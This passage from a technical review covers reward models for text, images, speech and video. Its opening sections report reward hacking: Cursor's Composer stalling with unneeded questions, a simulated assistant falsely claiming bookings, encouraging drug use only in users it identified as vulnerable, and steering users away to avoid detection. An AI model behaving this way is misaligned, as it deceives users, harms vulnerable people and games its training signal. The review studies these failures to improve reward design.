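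In the other exploit, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from its edits, and it was not penalized for code it didn't write. This exploit was subtler because asking a question is sometimes the right choice. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor changed the reward. Tab also received zero reward for staying silent, which was meant to let it avoid bad suggestions, but Composer was expected to complete tasks, so the same rule let it avoid work it should have done.

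At Meta, training on heart reactions led the model to ask fewer questions, the opposite of what happened at Cursor. Users seldom give a question a heart, and Meta's classifier counts a missing heart against the response, whereas Cursor's reward did not penalize questions. Neither reward measured whether a question was worth asking.

### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on a live product gives a model more to exploit, but argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulated task gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object if it doesn't work. They reason that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model, and each attempted hack reveals a flaw to fix.

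Most of the argument depends on that "if". In OpenAI's live test, users' reactions were the evidence in favor of the flawed model, and a larger test with the same measures would presumably have strengthened the case for release. Users did expose the flaw, but through a public backlash after the release. Cursor, too, noticed the needless questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, not from a fall in its reward.

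The argument works better for code than for advice. If an edit breaks a program, the programmer will often find out the same day and complain or undo it. Someone whose bad business plan is praised by the assistant may not learn that it's bad until months after giving the thumbs-up. Even with code, users can't object to a security hole they haven't noticed.

A simulation published before the GPT-4o incident points to a harder case, in which most users have nothing to complain about. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from language models that played the users. In one setting, the assistant's booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it, and the assistant learned to claim that it had made the booking. In another, users talked about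 problems such as a temptation to take drugs, and gave a thumbs-up if the assistant encouraged the harmful behavior. The assistant learned to encourage it within a few rounds of training, although it had started out almost entirely harmless.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users in these therapy-like conversations vulnerable in this way. The assistant learned to recognize these users from their background descriptions, encouraged only them, and gave everyone else sensible advice. The result also held when the descriptions did not mention their gullibility.

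Harmful encouragement can raise average approval even if only a small minority of users respond well to it. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and they approve of harmful encouragement 90% of the time and of sound advice 30% of the time, while other users approve of sound advice 70% of the time. An assistant that gives everyone sound advice gets 69.2% approval. One that encourages the vulnerable users and gives everyone else sound advice gets 70.4%, which a developer looking at the average would see as a small improvement.

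Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not distinguish the assistant trained with 2% vulnerable users from the original model. Adding safety data, even up to 75% of the training examples, did little to reduce the harmful behavior but improved scores on such tests. Using a judge model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, it stopped the assistant from lying, but the assistant learned to talk users out of the trip instead, which is harder to detect.

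Williams and colleagues wrote the vulnerability into the simulated users' instructions and ran no tests with people, so their results don't show how many real users would reward such behavior. Simulated users can also react differently from human ones. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared the two and found that in conversations with human users, when either the user or the model became more sycophantic, the other tended to follow. When a simulated user became more sycophantic, the model became less so. This difference matters most for long conversations, and those in the 2024 study lasted only one or two exchanges. The finding about minorities requires only that some real people resemble the simulated users and that the model can identify those people.

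### User signals in a smaller role

More recent disclosures show companies that still collect user signals but rely on them less. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's team trained classifiers to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, add a heart, give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write feedback. They concluded that these classifiers were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, for four reasons:

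- Users often ignore an early clarifying question and give a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the classifier favors long answers over questions.
- Thumbs-up reactions cluster at the end of conversations, among thanks and good wishes, so the classifier favors flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the classifier can score well by recognizing the use.
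- The user's mood in earlier turns affects the prediction too much, and the quality of the latest response too little.

The main reward now comes from trained annotators' preferences. The classifiers that predict whether a user will continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up only help to rank candidate responses, and the best candidates become fine-tuning examples. This limits how far the signals can move the policy, because the policy only imitates responses that an existing model already produces. The earlier work on hearts also selected the best of several responses, but it repeated this over about 10,000 training steps, each starting from the policy that the previous steps had produced.

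Training too hard on a reward is still a danger when annotators replace users. For version 12, a reward model trained on public users' conversations scored the new model's responses higher than the old one's 70.7% of the time, a win rate above the usual 50% to 65%. A second reward model, trained on conversations with internal testers, scored the new responses higher only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, use per active user fell 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two reward models, as a warning.

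Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement, Meta's chosen measure of success, with use per active user rising by up to 19.4%. These gains don't show that users were better off, because a more flattering character might well keep people chatting for longer, just as the sycophantic GPT-4o candidate reportedly brought users back more often.

To reduce sycophancy, OpenAI scored responses for it and used the score as a reward in training, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In early live tests, sycophantic responses were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users than with the latest GPT-4o. This method works only for a fault that someone has already identified and can score. OpenAI also continued to train on user signals, including how often people switched models and which responses they preferred, but it used them for the router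 that decides which GPT-5 model answers a request. The router doesn't write responses, but it could still learn to choose whichever model flatters users more.

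## Reward models that judge answers about images

A text-only reward model can't check an answer against a picture. A *vision-language reward model* also receives the picture, so it could detect that an answer calls a red fence blue. In practice, such models often learn to pick the better answer from its wording alone.

### From picture to score

Developers start with a vision-language model, which already accepts images. Its vision encoder cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector, and a small connecting network converts these vectors to the size of the language model's token vectors. The language model then processes the image, prompt and response as one sequence. The computation at each token can use everything before it, so the network's state at the end of the response can reflect the image as well as the text.

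As with text, developers can then train a scoring head (a small final layer that outputs one number) with the Bradley-Terry loss, or have a judge model write which of two answers is better.

### The benchmarks

Researchers compare these models on collections of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,250 pairs, of which 749 test for hallucination (descriptions of things that aren't in the picture), 318 test reasoning and 183 come from general requests. To make the hallucination and general pairs hard, the researchers had four small vision-language models judge a large pool of existing pairs and kept the 3,785 that all four got wrong. Human checks reduced these to 932. A model that tends to make the same mistakes can therefore score far below the 50% expected from guessing. Qwen2-VL-7B, one of the four, scored 28%.

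*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) covers a broader range, with 5,211 pairs on general correctness, preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and questions about what a picture shows. The best judges got 72% of the pairs right in February 2025.

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (2026) has 1,000 pairs of answers for each of four tasks, three of which involve generated or edited images. The best judge in its published results, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, chose the experts' preferred answer in 75–80% of pairs, depending on the task, while people exceeded 90%. On reasoning about images, Gemini's accuracy ranged from 67% to 87% across kinds of pairs. These results are about a year old, so today's best models may well do better.

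### Design choices in BaseReward

*BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the main designs, including a hybrid that writes a critique and then scores it with a head, using the same set of about 200,000 comparisons. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over each benchmark's categories.

| Design | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
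| Scoring head | 64.5 | 75.6 |
| Written critique, then a scoring head | 63.9 | 62.8 |
| Judge that only names the winner | 69.3 | 73.1 |
| Judge that reasons first (R1-Reward) | 72.5 | 64.1 |
| R1-Reward after reinforcement learning | 82.2 | 71.4 |

About 70% of R1-Reward's final lead over the scoring head on Multimodal RewardBench comes from two of the seven categories, safety and coding. Zhang and colleagues suspect that more training data in those two categories would narrow the gap.

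BaseReward uses a scoring head, partly because it takes much less compute to use in training. R1-Reward can only compare pairs, so ranking eight responses meant running it on all 56 ordered pairs, and it wrote out its reasoning each time. A scoring head processes each of the eight responses once and generates no text.

The usual scoring head is a single linear layer. Using two layers with a nonlinear function between them raised accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 71.2% to 76.5%. Without that function, the second layer added only half a point, which makes sense because two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one. Heads with three, four and five layers scored 71.4%, 69.1% and 73.5%. This uneven pattern suggests that differences of a few points may be noise.

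Comparisons of text answers without images can be useful training data. On Multimodal RewardBench, a model trained on 378,000 text-only pairs scored 71.4%, while one trained on two million pairs with images scored 69.8%. On VL-RewardBench, the text-trained model scored far lower, at 59.8% against 78.7%. Both models received the images during the tests, so the text-trained one may have relied on what its base model already knew about pictures. It is also possible that many of the pairs in Multimodal RewardBench can be judged by wording alone.

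Zhang and colleagues then used BaseReward to train a 3-billion-parameter policy. The best reward combined it with a check against the known answer:

$$R(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ matches the known answer} \\ \sigma(r(y)) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $r(y)$ is BaseReward's score. The next table shows the policy's results on MathVista, which tests mathematics with images, and on WildVision, which tests open-ended conversation.

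| Reward used in training | MathVista | WildVision |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.8 | 48.4 |
| Answer check | 63.1 | 46.4 |
| BaseReward | 60.9 | 54.0 |
| Both | 64.3 | 54.0 |

The answer check helped with mathematics and hurt conversation, while BaseReward did the reverse. Combining them kept both benefits, but the formula doesn't correct for the arbitrary offset in each prompt's Bradley-Terry scores. If two wrong answers score 4 and 5, their rewards are 0.982 and 0.993, almost as high as a correct answer's. If the offset were 9 points lower, their rewards would be 0.007 and 0.018.

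### Scoring by several criteria

A single score can't show whether an answer misread the picture or reasoned badly about it. VL-MDR, which Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Learning What Matters*, has 21 dimensions, such as object counting, object location and geometry. One head predicts from the image and question which dimensions matter and keeps the top three. A second head gives each dimension $k$ an importance $u_k$, also from the image and question alone, and a third gives the response a score $s_k$. The reward is a weighted average over the three selected dimensions:

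$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k} \alpha_k\,\sigma(s_k), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Suppose someone asks how many people are waiting at a bus stop, and the model gives counting a weight of 0.63, location 0.23 and scene 0.14. An answer with the wrong number might get 0.2 for counting, 0.8 for location and 0.9 for scene, for a reward of 0.44. An answer with the right number and a vaguer description might get 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, for a reward of 0.81. A developer can see that the first answer scored lower because of the count.

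Chen and colleagues trained several versions of their reward model on the same 200,000 comparisons. A version with an ordinary single score got 64.6% on VL-RewardBench, and the full method got 70.8%. A version trained without labels for which answer was better on each dimension still reached 68.7%, so most of the gain didn't depend on those labels. The labels may matter more for interpretation than for accuracy, because without them nothing ties the "counting" score to counting.

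VL-MDR took about half the computing time of judge models of the same size. However, three judge models filtered its training data, removing every pair on which they disagreed with one another or with the original label. This filtering removes mistakes, but probably also some of the difficult pairs that a reward model could learn the most from.

### Text-only shortcuts

A *text-only shortcut* is a pattern in the wording that lets a reward model pick the preferred answer without using the image. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested how well such patterns identify the preferred answer in three public datasets. In VLFeedback, OpenAI's GPT-4V judged answers to the same question. In POVID, the rejected answers are correct answers with false details inserted. In RLHF-V, people corrected the mistakes in a model's answers, and the corrected version counts as preferred.

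The researchers trained a reward model on each dataset, with and without the images, and tested it on new pairs from the same dataset. These are the percentages of pairs ranked correctly:

| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |

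Removing the images from both training and testing lowered scores by an average of only 1.2 points. The last row is the most worrying, because those models had the images throughout training and their scores still hardly depended on them.

The patterns don't carry over to other datasets. Average accuracy with images was 91.4% on the dataset used for training (*in-distribution*) and 68.1% on the other two (*out-of-distribution*). The model trained on POVID scored 100% on POVID but 47.8% on RLHF-V, slightly worse than guessing.

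Length explains some of this. The preferred answer is the longer one in 31.5% of POVID's pairs but in 67.8% of RLHF-V's, so a model that learned from POVID to prefer short answers would usually be wrong on RLHF-V. But text-only models remained nearly as accurate on test sets balanced for length. In POVID, the inserted details often have nothing to do with the question, so a model can learn to reject whichever answer contains irrelevant description.

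To see how much the normal models relied on shortcuts, the researchers split the pairs in each unfamiliar test set by whether a text-only model had ranked them correctly. The normal models, which had access to the images, were on average 39.5 points more accurate on the pairs the text-only model got right than on those it got wrong. Some gap is expected, since certain pairs are easy for any model, but this one is very large.

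### Giving more weight to pairs that need the image

Li, Wen and colleagues reduce the problem by training two reward models side by side, one with images and one without. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss of the model with images on a pair, and $\mathcal{L}_t$ the loss of the text-only model, the pair gets the weight

$$w = \frac{\mathcal{L}_t}{\mathcal{L} + \mathcal{L}_t}$$

and the model with images trains on $w\,\mathcal{L}$. Suppose the wording of a pair is misleading, so the text-only model has a loss of 1.50 and the other model a loss of 0.50. The weight is 0.75. If the wording gives the answer away, the losses might be 0.05 and 0.20, for a weight of 0.20. Training treats the weight as a fixed number, and the developers discard the text-only model afterward.

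The weight depends on how the two losses compare, so a pair that both models find easy gets 0.5, as does a pair that both find hard. The researchers also derive an approximation for well-trained models. If $\rho$ is the share of the uncertainty left by the text that the image removes, then

$$w \approx \frac{1}{2-\rho}$$

This value runs from 0.5, when the image adds nothing, to 1, when the image settles the question. In that idealized case, the most informative pairs count only twice as much as the least informative ones. No weighting can help if a dataset has hardly any pairs that require the image.

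Reweighting raised out-of-distribution accuracy from 68.1% to 78.5%, while in-distribution accuracy fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. It also helped in best-of-N selection, where the reward model picked one of 64 responses to each question. On MM-Vet, a test of varied visual skills, the policy scored 43.4 without selection. Selection with the standard reward model trained on RLHF-V lowered the score to 39.9, while selection with the reweighted model gave 44.5, slightly above the score without selection.

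### When a correct reward doesn't teach a model to look

A verifiable reward has no learned scorer that could rely on wording, but a policy can still earn it without learning anything from the pictures. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model on geometry problems, rewarding correct answers in the right format. In some runs they replaced every diagram with a text description, a plain gray image or nothing. They then tested all the models with the real diagrams. Before this training, the model solved 17.5% of the problems.

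| What accompanied each question in training | Gain in accuracy (points) | Share of the gain from real images |
|---|---|---|
| Real diagram | 23.8 | 100% |
| Text description | 17.1 | 72% |
| Nothing | 13.7 | 57% |
| Gray image | 12.5 | 52% |

A 7-billion-parameter model trained on gray images recovered 78% of the gain. Better formatting doesn't explain the effect, because training without diagrams still recovered just over half of the gain on questions for which the original 3B model had already given a readable answer.

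When the researchers removed the diagrams at test time, none of the trained models gained more than 5 points, so they all needed the diagrams. This shows only that the models use images, which they could do before training, but such a result is usually taken as evidence that training improved their vision.

Training with real images can even make perception worse. In two runs of 400 steps with real diagrams, accuracy on the geometry problems rose to 43.6% and 45.3%. But accuracy fell from 45.5% to about 41% on a separate test, where the model had to find a named point in a plot and read its coordinate.

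Ye and colleagues argue that a reward teaches a visual skill only if a correct answer requires that skill and the task is still learnable. To test this, they generated plots of labeled points with questions such as "Consider the point with the smallest y-coordinate. What is its x-coordinate?" They paired each plot with another that has the same question but a different answer. In one pair, the lowest point is at (−1, −1) in the first plot and at (6, −1) in the second, so a model that ignores the plots and gives the same answer to both can't be right each time.

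Learnability matters because the training algorithm compares responses to the same prompt, and it learns nothing about correctness if all of them are right or all are wrong. If each response is correct with probability $p$, the chance that a group of five contains both kinds is

$$1 - p^5 - (1-p)^5$$

This is 94% when $p$ is 0.5, 23% when $p$ is 0.95, and about 10% when $p$ is 0.02.

The researchers trained the 7B model on plots with 8 or 12 points and tested it on plots with 20. Accuracy rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 steps and to 87.5% after 100. Training on gray images for 30 steps brought essentially no gain.

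In a further experiment, they kept the real images but added a caption from which the model could read the answer. Rewards in training were just as high, yet the gain on new plots without captions fell from 32.3 points to 12.0. This is the strongest evidence for their argument, because the images, questions and reward were the same and the caption only removed the need to find the point in the picture.

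Training only on these plots lowered accuracy on ordinary visual questions from 50.9% to 41.9%. A training mix of one-third plots avoided this loss and kept over 80% of the gain in finding points. It is still unknown whether the approach works for photographs, since it is much harder to guarantee that a question about a photograph can't be answered without looking at it.

### Captions with one fact changed

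Developers can apply a similar idea to reward models by training on answers that differ only in a fact about the picture. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, do this without any human preference labels. They take a caption such as "two brown horses beside a red fence", change "red" to "blue", and train the reward model to score the original higher. The two captions have the same style and length, so the model can't rely on those. A simple program makes the changes, and it produces 22,000 pairs in 10 seconds. (Some pairs use cruder changes, such as shuffled sentences or the end of another image's caption.)

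The training is just as cheap. The researchers keep a Qwen3-VL model frozen and run the image, prompt and caption through it. They take the network's internal vectors at a layer somewhat below the top and average them over the caption's tokens to get one vector $\bar h$. The reward is

$$s = w \cdot \bar h$$

and $w$ is the only thing they train. For the 2-billion-parameter model, it consists of 2,048 numbers. The choice of layer matters a lot. In the 4B model, reading the vectors six layers below the top instead of at the top raised accuracy by 5.8 points on the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench. This is the only step that uses labeled comparisons.

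With the 32B model, this linear head scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, the head scored 59.9% and the same model used as a judge scored 64.6%, but a judge has to write out a verdict for each pair.

### Why the false captions define the reward

Training compares each true caption with the false captions in its batch, most of which are edits of other images' captions. For these comparisons, the researchers prove that the ideal score, up to a scale factor, is

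$$s^*(x,y) = \log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)} + C$$

where $p$ is the probability of caption $y$ among the true captions for image and prompt $x$, $q$ is its probability among the false ones, and $C$ is a constant. The reward is high for anything that is more common in the true captions, whether or not it has to do with accuracy.

Suppose 90% of a dataset's captions are correct, regardless of topic, and a developer uses captions of other images as the false examples. Those captions are usually about the wrong thing, but 90% of them correctly describe their own images. The factor of 0.9 appears in both $p$ and $q$ and cancels, so the ideal score measures only whether the topic fits. If the false caption is instead the original with its accuracy reversed, the correct version is labeled true in 90% of the comparisons. Its ideal score is then higher by log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, even though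 a tenth of the labels are wrong.

The experiments agree with the theory. A model trained only to distinguish true captions from captions of other images did so 99% of the time, but it did worse on Multimodal RewardBench than the same model without that training. In another test, a reward head trained on true captions written by people and false ones written by the policy scored 36% on the benchmark, apparently because it had learned to recognize human writing.

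Edited captions could also allow a text-only shortcut, since an edit may describe something odd, such as a purple motorcycle. When the researchers made edits that kept the caption true, the 2B head preferred the original in only 51% of cases, so it wasn't just detecting edits. It might still react to implausible facts. Training and testing the head without images, as Li, Wen and colleagues did, would help show whether it does.

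Even different edits of the same kind can produce different rewards. Li, Fan and colleagues ranked their pairs by how much the edit lowered the match between caption and image according to CLIP, an older model that scores such matches. They trained one head on the quarter with the largest drops and another on the quarter with the smallest. On the main categories of Multimodal RewardBench the two heads practically tied, at 59.7% and 60.3%. In judging hallucinations on VL-RewardBench, however, they scored 72.0% and 78.4%, a difference of 6.4 points. The head that was worse at this was 6.6 points better at judging reasoning. (CLIP reads only the beginning of a long caption, so the split also partly separates early edits from late ones.)

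### A better selector with a lower score

A policy's real mistakes may be very different from a swapped color, so Li, Fan and colleagues retrained the 2B head on 3,462 pairs of the policies' own answers, each with one right and one wrong. To tell right from wrong in captions, they used CHAIR, an automatic check for mentions of objects that are not in the picture. For questions, they compared the policies' answers with the known ones.

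They then used several heads to pick one of 16 captions for each image. The table shows the share of captions that mention an absent object, averaged over two sets of prompts and two policies.

| Selection method | Captions with an absent object |
|---|---|
| No selection (the policy's most likely caption) | 37.1% |
| 8B head trained on edited captions | 39.7% |
| 2B head retrained on the policies' mistakes | 32.1% |
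| Best possible choice | 7.7% |

The retrained head cut the rate by 5.1 points compared with no selection, while the head trained on edited captions did not lower it. On VL-RewardBench, the retrained head scored 61.5%, compared with 67.9% for the 2B head it replaced.

CHAIR provided both the training labels and the final measurement, and it checks only a fixed list of objects, so the improvement is narrower than a general drop in hallucination. A caption can improve its result by mentioning fewer objects, or by replacing object errors with errors in color and position, which CHAIR doesn't count. The measured rate also fell by 4.1 points on a set of caption prompts left out of training.

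Retraining doesn't have to lower benchmark scores either. The retrained 2B head did slightly better than its predecessor on the reasoning part of Multimodal RewardBench 2. With the 4B model, a head trained first on the edited captions and then on the policies' mistakes gained a point on VL-RewardBench.

### Choosing a reward model

Li, Wei and colleagues found a correlation above 0.9 between judge models' scores on VL-RewardBench and their best-of-N results on MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions with images. Li, Fan and colleagues found no such relation among their heads. For example, on hard questions answered by an 8B policy, the 2B head picked a correct answer 77.6% of the time and the 8B head 74.0%, although the 8B head ranks higher on VL-RewardBench. The two findings are compatible if the judge models differed widely in general ability, which would affect both measures. In that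 case, a benchmark can identify a poor reward model, but a lead of a few points is little reason to prefer one good candidate to another.

An overall score can also depend heavily on one flawed category. Trained with the same method, the 2B head scored 99.8% on the safety part of Multimodal RewardBench and the 8B head scored 18.7%. Neither had learned anything about safety. The 2B head tended to favor short answers and the 8B head long ones, and the correct answer in this category is usually the shorter one.

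Overlap between training and test data is another problem. VL-RewardBench takes many of its pairs from public datasets that developers also train on. Li, Fan and colleagues checked 1,247 pairs and found that 326 overlapped with one of these datasets, RLAIF-V. On those 326 pairs, models trained on RLAIF-V scored about 80%, against 60–64% for models not trained on it. On the remaining pairs, they scored no higher than the other models. This casts some doubt on BaseReward's score of 82.2% on the benchmark, because its 2.8 million training pairs appear to include RLAIF-V. VL-MDR's training data also include it.

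Li, Fan and colleagues recommend that developers test how well a reward model picks the best output from their own policy. A developer could sample 16 answers to each of a few hundred questions, have people or a program check them, and see which candidate reward model most often selects a correct one. Repeating the test without the images would show whether a reward model uses them. The results apply only to the current policy, so the developer would have to repeat the test as training changes the policy.

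## Reward models for speech, generated images and video

Vision-language reward models mostly compare written answers. Human comparisons of generated speech, images and video are much scarcer, so developers of speech models often reuse text comparisons. They convert both answers to audio with a text-to-speech program and keep the readers' preference as the label. This works only if listeners would have preferred the same answer.

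### The same answers, read and heard

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) tested that assumption in *Same Words, Different Judgments*. They took 100 prompts from PRISM, a public collection of conversations between people and language models, with two model-written responses to each. A text-to-speech program read the responses aloud in one neutral voice. The researchers recruited 106 people, randomly assigned each to read or to listen, and kept the 94 who passed an attention check. Participants read or heard the two responses in turn, rated each from 1 to 100 on a slider, and then chose a winner or a tie. Every response got about nine ratings in each format.

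One person's rating turned out to be a poor guide to what others would say. The researchers measured this with the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the responses themselves instead of from differences between raters or chance. For a single rating, this share $\rho$ was 0.31 for listeners and 0.24 for readers. The average of $k$ raters has a reliability of

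$$\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With three or four raters, it reaches about 0.5, which researchers conventionally call moderate. With nine, it reaches 0.80 for audio, above the usual 0.75 threshold for "good", and 0.74 for text, just below that threshold.

Text and audio ratings were about equally reliable, but they often produced different winners. Broukhim and colleagues averaged the ratings in each format to find the preferred response to each prompt. Readers and listeners preferred the same response for 53 of the 100 prompts, close to the 50 expected by chance.

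Longer responses got higher ratings in both formats, but the effect was about 40% larger in text. When listeners said they preferred one response, the median gap between their two ratings was 20 points, compared with 34 for readers. A developer who turned ratings into labels and treated any gap under 25 points as a tie would lose more than half of the listeners' stated preferences. The flat voice may explain some of the difference between the formats, because the most expressive of three other voices closed about 61% of it.

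### How much of the disagreement is noise

If two responses are about equally good, the winner depends on who is on the panel, so two panels of readers would often disagree too. Agreement between readers and listeners rose steadily as Broukhim and colleagues limited the comparison to prompts on which both panels had increasingly clear favorites, but this left fewer and fewer prompts.

They also ran a more direct check on a subset of 30 prompts, randomly splitting the panel for a single format in two. The halves agreed with each other on only 54% of winners in text and 56% in audio. Half a panel is noisier than a whole one, but if the rating differences follow a bell curve, two full panels using the same format would still agree on only about 59% of these winners. The 53% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so it isn't clearly lower. (The 59% is probably too low for the full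 set of prompts, because ratings in this subset were less reliable.)

Near-ties can't explain all the disagreement, though, because they pull agreement toward 50% but never below it. On the 40 prompts that made sense only in light of the previous turn, readers and listeners agreed on 32% of winners, compared with 65% on the self-contained prompts. With only 40 prompts, this could be luck. Stronger evidence is that the effect of the format varied between prompts by much more than chance would produce.

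The largest reversal came from a request for an interesting fact about fishes. One response gave three facts and the other gave one. Readers rated them 82 and 48, while listeners rated them 58 and 91. One listener objected that the user had asked for a single fact. The reversal is about five times the standard error implied by the published variation between ratings, which is too large to be noise, even for the most extreme of 100 prompts. For another prompt, one response ended with invented dialogue. Readers rated it 68 and its rival 66, but listeners, who cannot skip such a passage as readers can, rated them 34 and 75.

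Text comparisons therefore seem usable for speech when one answer is clearly better, but risky when the choice depends on length or on material a reader would skim. The study doesn't cover replies composed as speech, because language models wrote all the responses for readers.

### Real speech and good replies

A transcript also leaves out tone and timing. In *SDiaReward*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to detect them, using two kinds of pairs. About 9,400 training pairs contain a recording of people talking and a synthetic version of the same words, and the recording always counts as better. The recordings come from YouTube, acted television dialogue and a studio. In another 2,250 pairs, the same speech program reads two versions of a dialogue, one in a stiff written style and one rewritten with fillers and fragments, and the rewrite counts as better.

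The reward model starts from Qwen2.5-Omni, which accepts audio. It averages the network's internal vectors over the whole conversation and converts the average to a score. It is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. An instruction in the input specifies which of the two qualities to judge. The table gives the percentage of test pairs ranked correctly.

| Model | Real or synthetic speech | Spoken or written style |
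|---|---|---|
| SDiaReward (7B) | 96.6 | 97.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.6 | 98.8 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 51.1 | 98.0 |

General models can already recognize a conversational style, probably because it shows in the words. SDiaReward is better at telling real speech from synthetic speech, but a voice assistant produces only synthetic speech, so its developer needs a scorer that ranks synthetic replies against one another. The pairs of real and synthetic speech also contain the same words on both sides, so they don't train the model to judge whether a reply answers the question.

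The labels are only a rough guide to what listeners like. Annotators who judged 20 randomly chosen pairs agreed with the labels 76.7% of the time (±9.5 points). SDiaReward agrees with the labels more often than people do, which suggests that it relies partly on cues that listeners don't notice or don't care about. Its accuracy was 100% on the YouTube recordings, which might well be identifiable by their recording conditions.

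Lu and colleagues argue that SDiaReward does more than detect artifacts. It was 91% to 98% accurate on speech from three programs not used in its training, while a detector of fake audio fell to 39% on one of them. SDiaReward therefore does not depend on the quirks of a single program, but the task was still to separate real speech from synthetic. More encouragingly, it gave an average score of 0.29 to a program designed for dialogue, and −0.04 and −0.62 to two that were not. That ordering may reflect how natural their speech sounds.

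However, SDiaReward's scores aren't comparable between clips from different sources. The researchers added a penalty of $(r_+ + r_-)^2$ to the loss to keep scores centered on zero, where $r_+$ and $r_-$ are the scores of the better and worse clip. Even so, the median real studio recording scored −0.24, lower than the average synthetic clip from the dialogue program. The researchers have not yet used SDiaReward to train a speech model.

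### Criteria in plain language

People can want different things from the same output, so one fixed score may not serve them all. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a reward model that takes a criterion as input along with the prompt and the response. For example, two sound clips might both depict a woman speaking, followed by a dog barking and whimpering. One clip might be preferred when the criterion is clear speech, and the other when it is how easily the sounds can be told apart.

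Their benchmark has 3,725 human-labeled pairs from nine tasks. Four involve written answers, either to a text-only prompt or about an image, video or sound. The other five involve generated images, edited images, videos, sounds and 3D objects. Three doctoral students wrote the criteria and labeled each pair with the better output or a tie.

For training, Jin and colleagues gathered 248,000 ordinary comparisons and made 69,000 more with criteria attached. For each of the latter, GPT-4o wrote a criterion that favored one side of an existing pair, and three other models checked that the label fitted. The researchers then used the Bradley-Terry loss to train MiniCPM-o 2.6, which accepts text, images and audio. Without the 69,000 pairs, the model's accuracy on the benchmark fell from 65.4% to 58.7% overall and from 75.3% to 54.9% on text answers, so ordinary comparisons alone did not teach the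 model to follow a stated criterion.

The next table shows accuracy with ties included, averaged over all the models that the researchers tested and for Omni-Reward alone.

| Task | Average of all models | Omni-Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Text answers | 67.3 | 75.3 |
| Generated images | 55.3 | 58.4 |
| Generated video | 55.6 | 64.1 |
| Generated 3D objects | 54.0 | 67.9 |
| Edited images | 48.6 | 59.0 |
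| Generated sound | 34.8 | 64.0 |

Most models were weakest on sound, edited images and 3D objects. Omni-Reward itself was weakest on generated and edited images. Its result on sound is surprising because its training comparisons included text, images and video but no sound.

The scoring rule exaggerates that gain. For models that output scores, the researchers picked whichever cutoff for a tie gave the highest accuracy on the benchmark itself. Judge models didn't have this advantage, and the original MiniCPM, used as a judge, scored only 21.9% on sound. An earlier version of the study, *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), also gives results without ties, where the score on sound rises from 54.8% to 66.4%.

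Omni-Reward roughly matched the best general model in the comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 66.5% on the seven tasks without audio. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so current models may do considerably better. Omni-Reward scored 76.3% on VL-RewardBench, but its training data include RLAIF-V, which overlaps with that benchmark.

### Video and sound together

A clip with a sharp picture and clean sound can still fail if the two don't fit together. In *VA-Judger*, Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge video clips with sound. It scores each of two clips from 1 to 10 on five qualities (match to the prompt, fit between picture and sound, sound quality, picture quality, and coherence), then picks the better one.

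The training starts with 4,390 easy pairs from generators of clearly different quality, for which Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the example judgments. In a pilot with 200 easy pairs, Gemini had agreed with people 80% of the time. Each hard pair consists of two clips that the same generator made from the same prompt. Gemini agreed with people on only 60% of 200 hard pairs, so annotators labeled all 9,146 and marked which qualities decided their choice. Gemini again wrote judgments, and the researchers kept the 4,436 that matched both the annotators' choice and their reasons.

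Reinforcement learning then rewards the judge for being right for the same reasons as the annotator:

$$R = \tfrac12\,(r_{\text{answer}} + r_{\text{reasons}})$$

The first term is 1 if the judge picks the annotator's clip and 0 otherwise. The second is the share of the annotator's reasons on which the judge scores that clip higher. Suppose an annotator preferred the second clip for its sound quality and coherence. If the judge picks that clip but scores it higher only on coherence, the reward is 0.75.

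VA-Judger agreed with people on 68.4% of 1,150 test pairs, and on 63.4% of the pairs from generators not used in its training. Before tuning, the model reached 57.8%, and the best combination of seven automatic measures reached 58.7%.

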